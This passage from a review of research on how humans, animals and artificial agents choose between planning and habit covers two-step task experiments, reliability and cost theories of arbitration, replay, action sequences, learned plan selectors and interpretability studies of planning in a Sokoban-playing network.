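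Lee and colleagues scanned people while they made two choices in a row to collect coins, and varied how predictable the transitions were and which coins counted. Activity in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex, on the lower outer side of the frontal lobe, and in the frontopolar cortex, at its very front, tracked how reliable the predictions of the planning and model-free systems were, and how the two compared. When planning had more weight in the model, the link between these regions and areas that carry model-free values weakened. This suggests that the brain may favour planning by suppressing the model-free system, which is consistent with some of the rat experiments.

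### Unpredictable steps and extra options

In *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2019) repeated the test with 24 people, 22 of them in a scanner, and added a second change. Transitions were split either 90/10 or 50/50, and the second step offered either two options or four. People worked for silver, red and blue tokens whose cash values changed on every trial, so a good choice depended on the current values. A silver token, for example, might be worth 6 cents on one trial and 1 cent on the next.

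People planned less when the transitions were unpredictable, as the reliability rule implies. Kim and colleagues had also expected four options to make planning too demanding, but people planned more with four options than with two. With four options, they fell back on model-free choices only when the transitions were also unpredictable. The conclusion rests partly on the best of 117 versions of the model, but a simpler measure, how often people chose as a perfect planner would, also rose with the number of options.

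The uncertainty theory can accommodate this. With more options, a person has less experience of each, which reduces the accuracy of cached values more than that of planning, as in the simulated rat that worked for two foods. But more options also mean more branches to search, which should add noise to the plan. A cost theory has a similar problem, since extra options increase both the work of planning and what a person may gain from it. Neither kind of theory predicts whether more options will favor planning or habit without further assumptions about the sizes of these opposing effects.

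The scans again linked the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex to the reliability of both systems, and its signal was weaker when the task was complex. Activity there most closely followed the higher of the two reliabilities. The brain couldn't choose a system from that value alone, because it would be 0.8 whether the planner scored 0.8 and the cache 0.4, or the other way round. The region may be part of an arbiter, but neither scanning study tested whether changing the signal shifts the balance. Smittenaar and colleagues aimed their stimulation higher up in the frontal lobe.

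Unpredictable transitions are also a problematic test of the uncertainty theory, which distinguishes ignorance of the odds from chance itself. Someone who knows that a transition is 50/50 still makes state prediction errors as large as those of someone who is guessing, so under the reliability rule, randomness in the world makes the planner look less reliable. Even odds also make planning less useful, because a person can reach the place she wants only half the time however well she plans. A cost theory therefore predicts less planning too.

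### A larger test of reliability

Ding's (2025) Caltech doctoral thesis, *Core Reinforcement Learning Computations Underlying Distinct Behavioral Strategies*, addressed part of this problem. In a space-mining version of the two-step task, people flew to a planet and then to a landing pad. The landing pad was more predictable in some blocks than in others, but the average reward stayed the same. Ding also varied the size of the rewards to produce larger or smaller model-free errors. Finally, Ding varied whether rewards depended on the state people reached or on the stimulus, which changed how well a planner could predict reward.

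All three changes shifted planning in the expected direction among 452 people online.

| Change | Effect on planning, 452 people | Effect on planning, 226 people |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model-free reward errors | More (p < .0001) | More (p < .001) |
| More predictable landing pads | More (p = .009) | Not reliable (p = .056) |
| Smaller planner's reward errors | More (p < .0001) | More (p = .008) |

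Predictable landing pads had the weakest effect, although this change best separates reliability from reward. The other two changes are harder to interpret. Larger errors came from changing the sizes of the rewards, which may also have changed how much a good choice was worth. When rewards don't depend on the state a person reaches, there is less point in working out how to reach it. People who weighed the benefits of planning against the effort it takes could have shifted in the same way.

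Ding also checked the same data for evidence of Keramati's and Pezzulo's cost theories and found none. This is only weak evidence against the theories, because the experiment was designed to vary reliability and the check was an afterthought. A fair test needs a task in which planning earns people more.

### Making planning worth the effort

The original two-step task fails that requirement because planning earns almost nothing extra. Akam and colleagues had found this in simulations, and in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, Kool and colleagues report the same for real players. Among 197 people, those who planned more did not reliably earn more (r = 0.10). Anyone who weighed the effort of planning against its benefits would therefore have had little reason to plan, however large the prize.

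This happens because the first choice makes only a small difference to the chance of winning, and a single win or loss is weak evidence of which option is better. If one option wins 60% of the time and another 40%, the better one still loses on four trials out of ten. Knowing exactly how to reach each screen doesn't help a planner much when it has such poor information about the rewards there.

The redesigned task in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* used two pairs of spaceships. It also replaced win-or-lose outcomes with points that drifted from trial to trial, so each visit to a planet showed its current value. Among the 184 people who played this version, those who planned more tended to earn more (r = 0.55). On average, the group also planned more than players of the original task. They may have noticed that planning earned more points, but they could also lose points in the new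 version, which may have made them more careful.

*Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* (2017) tested this more directly by varying the stakes. At the start of each trial, a cue showed the player whether rewards would be normal or five times as large, in random order. People planned more on high-stakes trials in the redesigned task, but higher stakes made no detectable difference in the original task.

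The contrast between the games suggests that people had learned which game made planning worthwhile. If large prizes alone made them think harder, they should have done so in both. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the games differ in other ways. For instance, the redesigned game has no rare transitions to misunderstand, so extra attention may lead to good planning more easily.

The uncertainty theory doesn't predict the effect. Multiplying every reward by five multiplies both systems' variances by 25. If the planner's variance is 0.010 and the cache's is 0.008, they become 0.25 and 0.20, so the cache's estimate is still more certain. The reliability rule does slightly better if the brain measures its errors in raw points, because a large prize can then produce a large model-free error and shift the balance towards planning. But that shift would come after the result, when the next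 trial might have low stakes. People planned more on the same trial that the cue had marked as high-stakes.

### Learning when planning is useful

People usually aren't told when planning is worthwhile. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) asked whether they can learn this from experience. The study had 140 students play the redesigned spaceship task. Without telling the students, the researchers varied how often the pair of ships changed during the first 125 trials. One group saw the same pair as on the previous trial 80% of the time, while the other group saw a switch to the other pair 80% of the time.

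A player who keeps seeing the same pair can repeat whichever ship did well, so planning should matter more when the pairs alternate. Simulations confirmed this, though the difference was small. Simulated players that planned more earned somewhat more when the pairs alternated (r = 0.17), but not reliably more when the same pair repeated (r = 0.04).

Both groups then played another 125 trials in which repeats and alternations were equally common. The students who had trained with alternating pairs had an average w of 0.79, compared with 0.67 for the others, a modest difference of four tenths of a standard deviation (d = 0.4). Because both groups were now playing the same game, the difference must have come from what they had learned earlier.

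The result fits the proposal by Kool and colleagues that people remember how well planning has worked. A rule based on recent errors could also explain the first phase, because cached values are more up to date when the same pair returns. Under that rule, though, the difference should fade as new errors replace old ones, at a speed that depends on a learning rate nobody measured here.

A simpler explanation is that alternation gave students more practice at connecting the two pairs, which made them better at planning but no more inclined to plan. The repetition group was also more likely to choose the same ships again regardless of reward, which resembles the value-free habits that Miller and colleagues describe. The difference in planning appeared only in the fitted w. When Held and colleagues analysed the choices directly, the groups did not differ reliably in how far they carried a result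 from one pair to the other.

### The amygdala and another kind of arbitration

The amygdala, a small structure deep in the temporal lobe, may help choose between ways of learning. In *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty*, Woo, Costa and colleagues (2025) analysed the choices of monkeys that picked one of two pictures by looking at it. In some blocks, one picture was rewarded more often regardless of its position, and in others, one side of the screen was rewarded more often regardless of the picture shown there. The monkeys had no cue to which kind of block they were in, and the better option changed partway through.

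The six healthy monkeys gradually gave more weight to whichever kind of learning suited the block. Four monkeys with damage to the amygdala on both sides shifted weight towards the wrong kind about as readily as towards the right one. Three monkeys with damage to the ventral striatum were worse at learning about pictures, but their arbitration between the two kinds of learning was relatively intact.

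This is only indirect evidence about habit and planning. Both systems in the experiment learn from past rewards, one about pictures and the other about sides, and neither looks ahead to what an action will cause. The brain might use the same mechanism to choose between any two sources of prediction. Charpentier, Wu and colleagues found that prediction errors also affect how people weigh their own experience against what they see others do. But a monkey without an amygdala might still choose normally between planning and habit.

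The study is more directly useful for testing how the brain might measure reliability. The size of each system's errors explained the monkeys' choices less well than the value each system gave to the chosen option, and a calculation shows why. Suppose choosing a picture brings a reward 60% of the time. A system that has learned this predicts 0.6, so its error is 0.4 after a reward and 0.6 after none, an average of 0.48. A system that has learned nothing and always predicts 0.5 has an average error of 0.5. These errors hardly differ, even though only the first system has learned the odds. The values, 0.6 and 0.5, are easier to tell apart.

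### How the theories fare

| Finding | Uncertainty or reliability | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A second task reduces planning | Fits | Fits |
| Prefrontal stimulation reduces planning | Fits | Fits |
| Unpredictable transitions reduce planning | Fits the reliability rule | Fits if planning then earns less |
| More options increase planning | Needs an extra assumption | Needs an extra assumption |
| High stakes increase planning where it pays | Not predicted | Fits |
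| Past usefulness of planning affects later planning | Fits only if old errors fade slowly | Fits if people remember what planning earned |

The stakes experiment is the best evidence that the brain weighs the benefit of planning against the effort. The idea that it compares how reliable planning and habit are is best supported by prefrontal signals, which two separate scanning studies found, and by the small effect of predictable landing pads. The two ideas are compatible, because a brain could use recent errors to estimate how much planning would improve a choice, then compare that improvement with the effort. Kool and colleagues allow for this combination.

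If w is a poor measure of planning, some of these results are weakened more than others. Otto's and Smittenaar's results depend on how people respond to rare transitions. If distraction or stimulation made a volunteer misremember the transitions, that person would have looked less like a planner while still trying to plan. The stakes effect in the redesigned task is less open to this criticism because there are no rare transitions to dismiss as flukes, but a player can still forget where a ship goes. Held's result depends most heavily on w. Kim's measure of ideal choices doesn't require w, and the changing token prices make each trial close to a devaluation test. However, the best-fitting model-free learner in that study kept separate cached values for trials on which silver, red or blue was worth most, which would let it follow many price changes without planning.

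None of these studies used a standard devaluation test, though Smittenaar and colleagues predict that disrupting the right prefrontal cortex would also make people less sensitive to devaluation.

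## How habits start, steer and shorten planning

Habit and planning can handle different parts of the same task, although theories of arbitration treat them as competing for control of a single action. The driver who has forgotten the pharmacy, for example, may find her usual road closed and plan a detour, while still heading home out of habit.

### Habit picks the goal

Planning requires a goal, but everyday life offers too many to evaluate one by one. Cushman and Morris (2015), in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*, propose that people choose a goal by habit, because it has led to reward in similar situations, and then plan how to reach it.

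They tested this with variants of the two-step task. One version has four actions, and each trial offers two of them. Actions 1 and 3 usually lead to a blue screen, and actions 2 and 4 to a red one. Occasionally an action leads to a green screen instead, which is equally likely for all four. A volunteer who picks action 1 is therefore aiming for blue, even if she ends up on green.

Suppose she picks 1, lands on green and wins. The next trial offers her 3 or 4. In the table, every value starts at 0.5, the learning rate is 0.2, and green comes up 10% of the time (these numbers are invented).

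| What the win changes | Value of action 3 (to blue) | Value of action 4 (to red) |
|---|---|---|
| Cached value of action 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Planner's value of the green screen | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Cached value of aiming for blue | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Only the last learner prefers action 3. An ordinary cache credits action 1, which isn't on offer, and a planner credits green, which actions 3 and 4 reach equally often, so no mix of the two produces a preference. Yet in several experiments, wins of this kind influenced whether volunteers chose the other action with the same goal. The volunteers hadn't just taken that action or visited blue, so the reward must have become attached to the goal they were aiming for.

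People may also stick with a goal whether or not it paid. *Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning* reports that people carry over the goal of avoiding punishment from earlier trials. *Building momentum* models persistence with both ingredients, a learned value for each goal and a tendency to stay with the current one. In simplified form,

P(stay) = σ(c + βA)

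A is the value of the current goal minus that of the best alternative, β is how much this difference matters, c is the general tendency to stay with the current goal, and σ converts the total into a probability. If c is 1, β is 2 and the current goal is worth 0.3 less than the best alternative, the total is 0.4 and the person stays 60% of the time. Persistence that doesn't depend on reward can't explain the green-screen result, because it would keep a volunteer aiming for blue as much after a loss as after a win.

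Planning with a wrong model could also explain the choice of action 3. For example, someone who thinks that a win on green means blue is lucky today would pick it. Hare and Feher da Silva suspect that many volunteers in the original task planned with a wrong model.

If people do choose goals by habit, flexible behaviour is weaker evidence of goal-directed control than it looks. The driver has to know the roads to take her detour, but she could take it even if she no longer had a good reason to go home.

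### Planning a few steps, then reading the cache

Planning can also begin normally and stop early. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, propose that people look ahead as far as time and memory allow and use a cached value for whatever lies beyond. They call this plan-until-habit. Leaving out chance and discounting, the value of an action is

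Q(s,a) = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ + max Q_habit(sₖ,a′)

Here k is the number of steps the planner looks ahead, r₁ to rₖ are the rewards it predicts along the way, and sₖ is the state where it stops. The last term is the best cached value in that state. Choice is purely model-free when k is 0 and becomes pure planning when k is large enough to reach the end.

A hypothetical rat must press a lever, pull a chain and enter the magazine to get a pellet worth 1. After long practice, all three actions have a cached value of 1. Another lever reliably brings sugar water worth 0.6. The rat then eats pellets elsewhere and falls ill, so a pellet is now worth 0 to it.

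| Steps planned | Where the search stops | Value of the pellet lever | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At the lever | 1 (cached) | Pellets |
| 1 | At the chain | 1 (cached) | Pellets |
| 2 | At the magazine | 1 (cached) | Pellets |
| 3 | At the pellet | 0 (foreseen) | Sugar water |

A two-step search from the lever misses the devaluation because it stops one step short of the pellet. If the experimenter put the same rat in front of the chain, a two-step search would reach the devalued pellet, and the rat would have no reason to pull. The same rat could therefore look habitual at the lever and goal-directed at the chain, even though it plans equally far each time.

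Such a rat would also recover sooner than one that relied only on cached values. Suppose it goes through the sequence once and eats a pellet that is now worth 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, the cached value of entering the magazine drops to 0.5. At the lever, a rat that plans two steps ahead uses this new value immediately and switches to sugar water. The lever's own cached value is still 1 and won't start to fall until the third trial.

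Keramati and colleagues added a third step to the two-step task to look for planning of intermediate depth. The first choice led to one of two screens, where a second choice led to one of four final places. Each choice had a common result (70%) and a rare one (30%). Only one final place held a point at a time, and the point stayed there for about five trials before moving. Fifteen people had two seconds for each response, and another fifteen had 0.7 seconds.

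After a win, the strategies recommend different first choices:

| Transitions on the winning trial | Full planning | One step, then cache | Cache only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, then common | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Common, then rare | Switch | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare, then common | Switch | Switch | Repeat |
| Rare, then rare | Repeat | Switch | Repeat |

A full planner makes the first choice most likely to lead back to the final place where it was rewarded. After two rare transitions it repeats its first choice, because the second rare transition cancelled the effect of the first. A one-step planner makes the choice most likely to lead back to the same middle screen, whose options now have higher cached values, so only the first transition affects whether it repeats its first choice.

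Both groups showed the pattern of full planning, but it was stronger in the group with more time. The hurried group also clearly showed the one-step pattern, repeating their first choice more often when the first transition had been common (p < .001 after wins). In the group with more time, this pattern was reliable only after losses. The one-step pattern was stronger in the hurried group than in the other group after wins (p = .034), but not after losses (p = .9).

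This is better evidence of cooperation than a planning weight. If people only blended full planning with a cached value for the first choice, the first transition would make no difference on average, because full planning favors repeating that choice in one common case and one rare case, while the cache favors repeating it in all four. In both groups, the best-fitting model of the first choice combined full planning with plan-until-habit and left out the pure cache. People who relied more on the one-step strategy at the first choice also relied more on cached values at the second.

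However, the groups were small, and the one-step pattern could have another explanation. A volunteer in a hurry might plan all the way but wrongly assume that the winning place usually follows the screen she has just come from, and so aim for that screen. The results also don't fit habitual goal selection, which predicts that people repeat their first choice after a win whatever the transitions were. This mismatch may only mean that people use different strategies in different games.

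### Training the cache between choices

A planner can also do its work in advance. Dyna, an algorithm that the computer scientist Richard Sutton published in 1990, lets cached values choose every action but uses a learned model to improve them during idle moments. In a basic version, the agent repeats four steps:

1. Pick a state and action at random from past experience.
2. Use the model to predict the next state.
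3. Use the model to predict the reward.
4. Update the cached value as if this had really happened.

The ordinary model-free rule updates the cached values. The cache therefore gains some of the planner's flexibility, and choosing an action still takes no longer than looking up a number.

In *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making*, Gershman, Markman and Otto looked for this kind of training in people. Volunteers first learned, with no money involved, that option A led to one screen and option B to another. Next they chose only between A and B, which paid 2 cents and 1 cent, and nearly all came to prefer A. They then made choices only on the later screens, where the best option paid 2 cents on A's screen and 25 cents on B's. Finally they chose between A and B again, ten times, without seeing what they earned.

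Nobody had gone from B to the 25 cents in one go while earning money, so an ordinary cache would have had no chance to connect them. Dyna can connect them. Take the cached values after the second stage as 2 for A and 1 for B, and the learning rate as 0.5. When the agent replays B, it predicts 1 cent now and 25 on the next screen:

Q(B) ← 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 25 − 1) = 13.5

Replaying A raises its value only from 2 to 3, so the agent now prefers B.

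A correct planner would stay with A, because only the first choice paid in the final stage and A still paid more. Neither system alone should make the mistake of switching to B, but many volunteers did. The experimenters also distracted some of the volunteers by asking them to count high-pitched tones.

| Experiment | Condition | Chose B before | Chose B at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No tones | 12% | 56% |
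| 1 | Tones during the later-screen choices | 11% | 41% |
| 2 | Same tones, 30 later-screen choices | 13% | 33% |
| 2 | Same tones, 50 later-screen choices | 10% | 54% |
| 3 | Same tones, no rest | 12% | 40% |
| 3 | Same tones, then three minutes' rest | 11% | 54% |
| 4B | No tones | 10% | 46% |
| 4B | Tones during the final choices | 8% | 48% |

The most informative condition was a three-minute rest, during which volunteers listened to a Prokofiev piano piece and learned nothing new about the game. Afterwards, they switched to B more than people who had continued without a break. Dyna predicts this because a rest allows more replays. Distraction during the final choices made no detectable difference, which suggests that people weren't doing demanding planning at that point.

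Poor learning alone doesn't account for the pattern. Distracted volunteers did learn less well which coins were where, so they may have had less to plan with. But those with 50 later-screen choices switched to B at least as much as undistracted people did, even though they still picked the better coin less often.

Gershman and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out every kind of competition. The volunteers may have planned two steps ahead at the end because they misunderstood what counted toward their earnings. Experiment 4B's clearer instructions said that earnings would not depend on second-stage choices, but someone could still take this to mean that B's valuable screen was worth reaching. The plan also only requires knowing that B leads to the quarters, which a person could probably work out while counting tones. The rest period doesn't have to involve automatic replay either,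 since a student with three minutes to spare may just think about the game.

The brain has a plausible mechanism for replay. When rats rest or sleep, cells in the hippocampus fire in sequences that retrace paths through a maze. Gershman and colleagues cite recordings in which this firing was coordinated with activity in the ventral striatum.

Replay explains the behaviour of overtrained rats less well. A rat that has learned an aversion to pellets usually has plenty of quiet time before the extinction test. If it spent that time replaying lever presses and magazine entries with the pellets at their new value, its cached values should fall and it should press less, but it keeps pressing. Perhaps rats replay well-practised actions too rarely, though that would need its own test.

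Planning may also improve the cache by identifying what caused a reward. *Retrospective model-based inference guides model-free credit assignment* gives the example of a card player who wins early hands and later realises that a card shark let him win. After that, he shouldn't credit his own play for those wins.

### Sequences that run as a unit

Amir Dezfouli and Bernard Balleine suggested in 2012 that a habit is a whole sequence of actions that practice has joined together, and that a planner launches the sequence as a unit. Melnikoff and colleagues give the example of a regular tea drinker, who puts the teabag in the pot, adds hot water and pours the tea. With practice these become one action, making tea, in which each movement sets off the next. According to *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control*, William James already thought that people deliberate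 only now and then, mainly to choose and launch habitual actions.

In this account, the planner compares "make tea" with other options but doesn't evaluate the steps within it. If the tea drinker remembers halfway through that her guest wanted coffee, she may still pour the tea, because nothing evaluates the outcome in the middle of the sequence. The theory therefore doesn't need a separate habit system competing to control each movement.

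Habitual action sequences can also produce behavior that looks like the use of cached values. Suppose a volunteer in the two-step task picks A, reaches screen Y through a rare transition, presses the left key and wins. If she credits the whole sequence "A, then left", she will choose A again, just like a model-free learner. But if A now takes her to screen X, she will tend to press left there too, although the left key on X selects something else.

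Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, used this to test two theories. If habits are sequences of actions, a habitual first choice should lead to a habitual second one. If an arbiter chooses between habit and planning separately at each step, a habitual first choice shouldn't make a habitual second one more likely. The volunteers' choices and reaction times matched the sequence theory. But sequences don't explain everything, since *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* also found signs of cached values.

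The theory has more trouble explaining why a rat starts pressing for pellets it hates. A planner that predicted the sequence's outcome would not start it. One solution is for the planner to store a single value for the sequence, based on how much reward it has brought before. That works, but the stored number is a cached value, which the theory had seemed not to need.

The rats' behaviour at the magazine also fits poorly with the idea that pressing and entering the magazine form a single unit. If they did, a rat that pressed should go on to enter, but Daw and colleagues cite weak evidence that overtrained rats don't always do so after devaluation. People can also depart from a practised sequence. In the study by Wagner and colleagues, the next step in the sequence biased people's choices but didn't determine them. An earlier study from the same line of research, *Interaction between habits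 as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure*, suggests giving people several conflicting choices in a row to see whether the sequence loses its influence.

### Where competition still fits

Many familiar findings fit both the view that habit and planning compete and the view that they cooperate. Distraction and time pressure should reduce planning whether the planner loses control to habit, looks fewer steps ahead or has less time to train the stored values that habits use. Insensitivity to devaluation after long practice also fits both views.

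Brain lesions are more informative. In Dyna, cached values alone choose the action, so a rat without a working habit system should have trouble choosing at all. But rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum still press the lever and respond to devaluation. In the sequence theory, a planner has to launch every habit, so damage to the planner should leave habits with nothing to start them. Yet rats with prelimbic lesions learn to press as fast as other rats, though they ignore the food's value. Strict versions of Dyna and the sequence theory therefore can't describe everything a rat does, but an intact brain might still use either method some of the time.

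Plan-until-habit explains the lesion results better. A rat without a planner would read the cache at once, while a rat without a cache would have to search all the way to the food, which is only two steps from the lever.

Habit and planning can also combine without an arbiter. In the model from *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, both feed into a single decision, whether they favour the same response or different ones. The paper shows that such a model can work, but doesn't compare its fit with that of arbitration models.

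Under plan-until-habit, by contrast, the brain still has to decide how many steps to plan before it relies on cached values. It could decide one step at a time, weighing the likely benefit of planning another step against the effort. But it can then stop too soon, as in the case of the rat three steps from its pellet. After the rat has planned two steps, the cached values all indicate that the pellet is good, so planning a third seems to offer little benefit.

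## Artificial agents that learn when to plan

An engineer who gives an artificial agent both a planner and a faster way of choosing needs some way to determine when the agent uses each. One option is to write the rule by hand. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation* (Shan, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated agents that search an area for a hidden target, mixing cached and planned values according to how reliable each system's recent predictions have been. The other option is to let the agent learn from reward when planning is worthwhile.

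### Training a selector

Labiosa and Hanna (2026), in *When to Plan*, took the second option. Their agent has a reactive policy, a learned mapping from situation to action that uses no search. It also has a planner, which searches a perfect model of the world for a short, medium or long sequence of moves. Whenever the last action or plan has finished, a selector chooses either the reactive policy or one of the three plan lengths.

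The agent has to reach a goal in as little time as possible. Each move takes 1 unit of time, and planning adds 0.5 units for each step of the plan. Ten reactive moves therefore take 10 units, while planning ten moves and then making them takes 15. The agent carries out each plan without checking along the way.

The reactive policy consists of four neural networks that learned by copying the planner on half of the tasks in each environment. On the other half, it often does badly. The selector doesn't see the task itself, because it would then be as lost as the reactive policy on unfamiliar tasks. Instead it receives the reactive policy's uncertainty, the distance to the goal and its own previous choice, along with the same information from its last three decisions. In environments where the agent picks from a fixed list of actions, the uncertainty is

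u = −Σ P(a) log P(a)

P(a) is the average probability that the four networks give to action a. If all four give going left a probability of 1, u is 0. If two give left a probability of 1 and the other two give right a probability of 1, each direction has an average probability of 0.5 and u is 0.69.

Calculating this score takes no search, so the selector can estimate whether planning is worthwhile without planning first. The uncertainty rule of Daw and colleagues required planning to make that estimate. But the score measures uncertainty and disagreement rather than error, so it can miss a mistake when all four networks, having learned from the same examples, are confident in the same wrong move.

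The selector learned through model-free reinforcement learning and was penalized only for time. Labiosa and Hanna compared it with agents that always reacted or always made plans of the same fixed length. The scores below are negative times, so scores closer to 0 are better.

| Environment | Selector | Best fixed strategy | Always react | Selector's choices that were reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
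| Box Push (push three boxes onto targets) | −24.3 | −44.7 (medium plans) | −133.0 | 44% |
| DoorKey (fetch a key, open a door) | −25.1 | −27.2 (medium plans) | −135.2 | 24% |
| Fetch (move a robot arm around obstacles) | −12.2 | −30.0 (long plans) | −132.4 | 77% |
| Maze | −19.3 | −24.5 (long plans) | −56.2 | 51% |
| Navigation | −39.6 | −41.2 (short plans) | −140.8 | 20% |

The selector outperformed the fixed strategies in all five environments, by a wide margin in Box Push and Fetch and by less than a tenth in DoorKey and Navigation. But fixed strategies are fairly weak baselines. Comparing the selector with a hand-written rule, such as "plan whenever u is above 0.3", would have been a harder test and shown how much the learning added.

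Labiosa and Hanna also retrained the selector with one input missing at a time. Without the history, its average score across the five environments fell from −24.1 to −43.5, and without the uncertainty it fell to −36.8. The history probably helps because a reactive policy can be confident and still get stuck, and only a lack of progress reveals this. Some of the hand-picked inputs helped little, and in Box Push the selector did better without the distance to the goal (−20.9).

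### What changed the selector's choices

The selector reacted more when more of the tasks were familiar to the reactive policy, and it stopped planning when all of them were. It also reacted more when planning took more time, even on some unfamiliar tasks where the reactive moves were poor. The selector thus responds to both uncertainty and the demands of planning, the two factors that rival theories of the brain emphasise. The only uncertainty involved is the reactive policy's, because the planner in these experiments is always right about the world.

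As the penalty for planning increased, the mix of short, medium and long plans stayed about the same. Labiosa and Hanna conclude that the selector had learned when to plan but not how far ahead. That seems a little too strong, because noise did change the length of its plans. When they made the agent's actions slightly unreliable, reactive choices rose from about 45% to 70% of the total, and long plans fell from roughly 20% to 5%. With still more noise, short and medium plans became slightly more common again.

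The effect of noise depends partly on the rule that the agent must finish every plan it starts. If one move in ten goes wrong, a 15-step plan runs as intended only about 21% of the time, compared with 59% for a 5-step plan. A reactive policy chooses each move from the current state. Noise would affect an agent less if it could replan partway through, so it might have less reason to switch to reacting.

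In a final experiment, the reactive policy kept learning from the planner's moves while the selector was also learning. Labiosa and Hanna ran it only in Box Push, DoorKey and Maze because it took much more computing time. At first the selector chose planning on unfamiliar tasks, which gave the reactive policy examples of the tasks it was bad at. As the four networks came to agree, the selector chose planning less often, and eventually it always chose the reactive policy.

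This looks a lot like what happens to an overtrained rat. But the experiment doesn't show whether the agent had formed a habit in the psychologists' sense, because nobody then changed the goal or made it worthless. Planning also disappeared in a setting where there was little left to plan for, since the agent kept practising on the same kinds of task in an environment that didn't change while it planned.

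### A network that learns when to simulate

The engineers supplied that agent's planner as a separate program. In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) had earlier built an agent that plans with the same network it uses to move. The network is recurrent, meaning its internal activity carries over from one step to the next and can serve as memory.

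The network played a maze game, as did 94 people. Each maze had 16 squares and a hidden goal. Each time players reached the goal, they were moved to a random square and had to find their way back, aiming to reach the goal as many times as possible in 20 seconds. At each step, the network could either make a move, which took 0.4 seconds, or run a simulation of up to eight moves, which took 0.12 seconds in total. It chose simulated moves the same way it chose real ones, and predicted where each would lead. It then received the simulated path as input, along with a signal for whether the path had reached the goal. Given these times, a simulation saves time if it shortens the route by more than 0.3 of a move on average.

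After training on eight million mazes, the network simulated on about 30% of its steps, mostly at the start of a return trip and far from the goal. When Jensen and colleagues prevented it from simulating, it reached the goal less often. It also did worse when they kept the number of simulations the same but shuffled their timing, which is good evidence that it had learned when simulating was useful. A simulation that reached the goal made the network more likely to take the first imagined move, and one that failed made that move less likely. Each simulation revises a single policy, so there is no arbiter choosing between a habitual answer and a planned one.

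People also paused longest at the start of a trip and far from the goal. Their thinking time correlated modestly with the network's probability of simulating in the same position, at 0.19, and the correlation fell to 0.07 after the researchers controlled for distance to the goal. Distance alone correlated more strongly with thinking time, at 0.27.

### Looking for a plan inside a network

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind (2019) trained a network that had no planner and no option to simulate. They used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so a single wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. It learned by model-free reinforcement learning and solved 99% of new levels, compared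 with 84% for a network designed to simulate ahead.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from relatively few examples and do better with extra time to compute, and their network did all three. But a network with many good rules of thumb might pass the same tests without planning.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked inside a network of this design. They counted it as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

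The researchers looked for plans using probes, simple programs that learn to extract information from a network's internal activity. In each layer, the network keeps 32 numbers for each square of the board. One probe used these numbers to predict whether a box would later leave that square, and in which direction. Another predicted how the player would arrive there. Both did far better than probes given only the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

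The researchers then watched the plans develop. In some levels, the network first represented a direct route that wouldn't work, then replaced it with a longer one. When they held the player still for five steps, the plan steadily became a better predictor of the player's later moves. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is the weakest part of the case, because it consists mainly of selected examples.

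Finally, they altered the plans. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and 200 in which one box could take a short or a long route to its target. The network normally chose the short one. To change this, they adjusted the numbers for particular squares:

new g = g + w

Here g is the set of numbers for a square, and w is the pattern that a probe reads as a prediction, such as "down" or "never". The researchers added the "never" pattern to squares on the short route and the appropriate direction pattern to the first square of the long route. The player then took the long route and solved the level 90% to 99% of the time, depending on the layer. With random patterns of similar size, it did so 28% to 34% of the time. Changing a box's route was harder and succeeded 56% to 81% of the time, compared with 4% to 32% for random patterns.

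These interventions matter because being able to predict what an agent will do doesn't show that it plans. A driver who always takes the same road home is easy to predict, even if she never thinks ahead. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied model-free agents that searched a large simulated landscape for food and water while avoiding predators. The agents first explored widely and then returned to good places by direct routes, and the researchers looked in the agents' internal activity for information about their future positions. This behaviour resembles planning, but it is weaker evidence than the Sokoban results, because an agent's future positions could be predictable even if it had no plan.

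### How the Sokoban network builds its plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the network's plan without probes. The network's memory has 96 channels, each holding one number per square. In many channels, a high number on a square means that a box or the player will later leave that square in a particular direction. The researchers classed 59 channels as carrying the plan. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing what the other 37 had stored reduced it by 10.5%.

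The researchers also worked out much of how the plan forms. The network marks the first squares of possible paths next to the boxes and targets. On each pass, its connections extend these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, favouring straight lines over turns. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it, leaving room for another. When two directions compete on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. In a level with two equally good routes, both appeared at first, but soon only one was left. After the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes remained.

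The network had therefore learned part of a model of the world, such as which square a push leads to, although nobody had trained it to predict this. But it doesn't calculate values the way the planner's formula does. The player loses points with every move, yet the numbers along a path don't decline with the path's length. The network tends to pick short routes only because they link a box to a target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this by getting it to take the longer of two paths.

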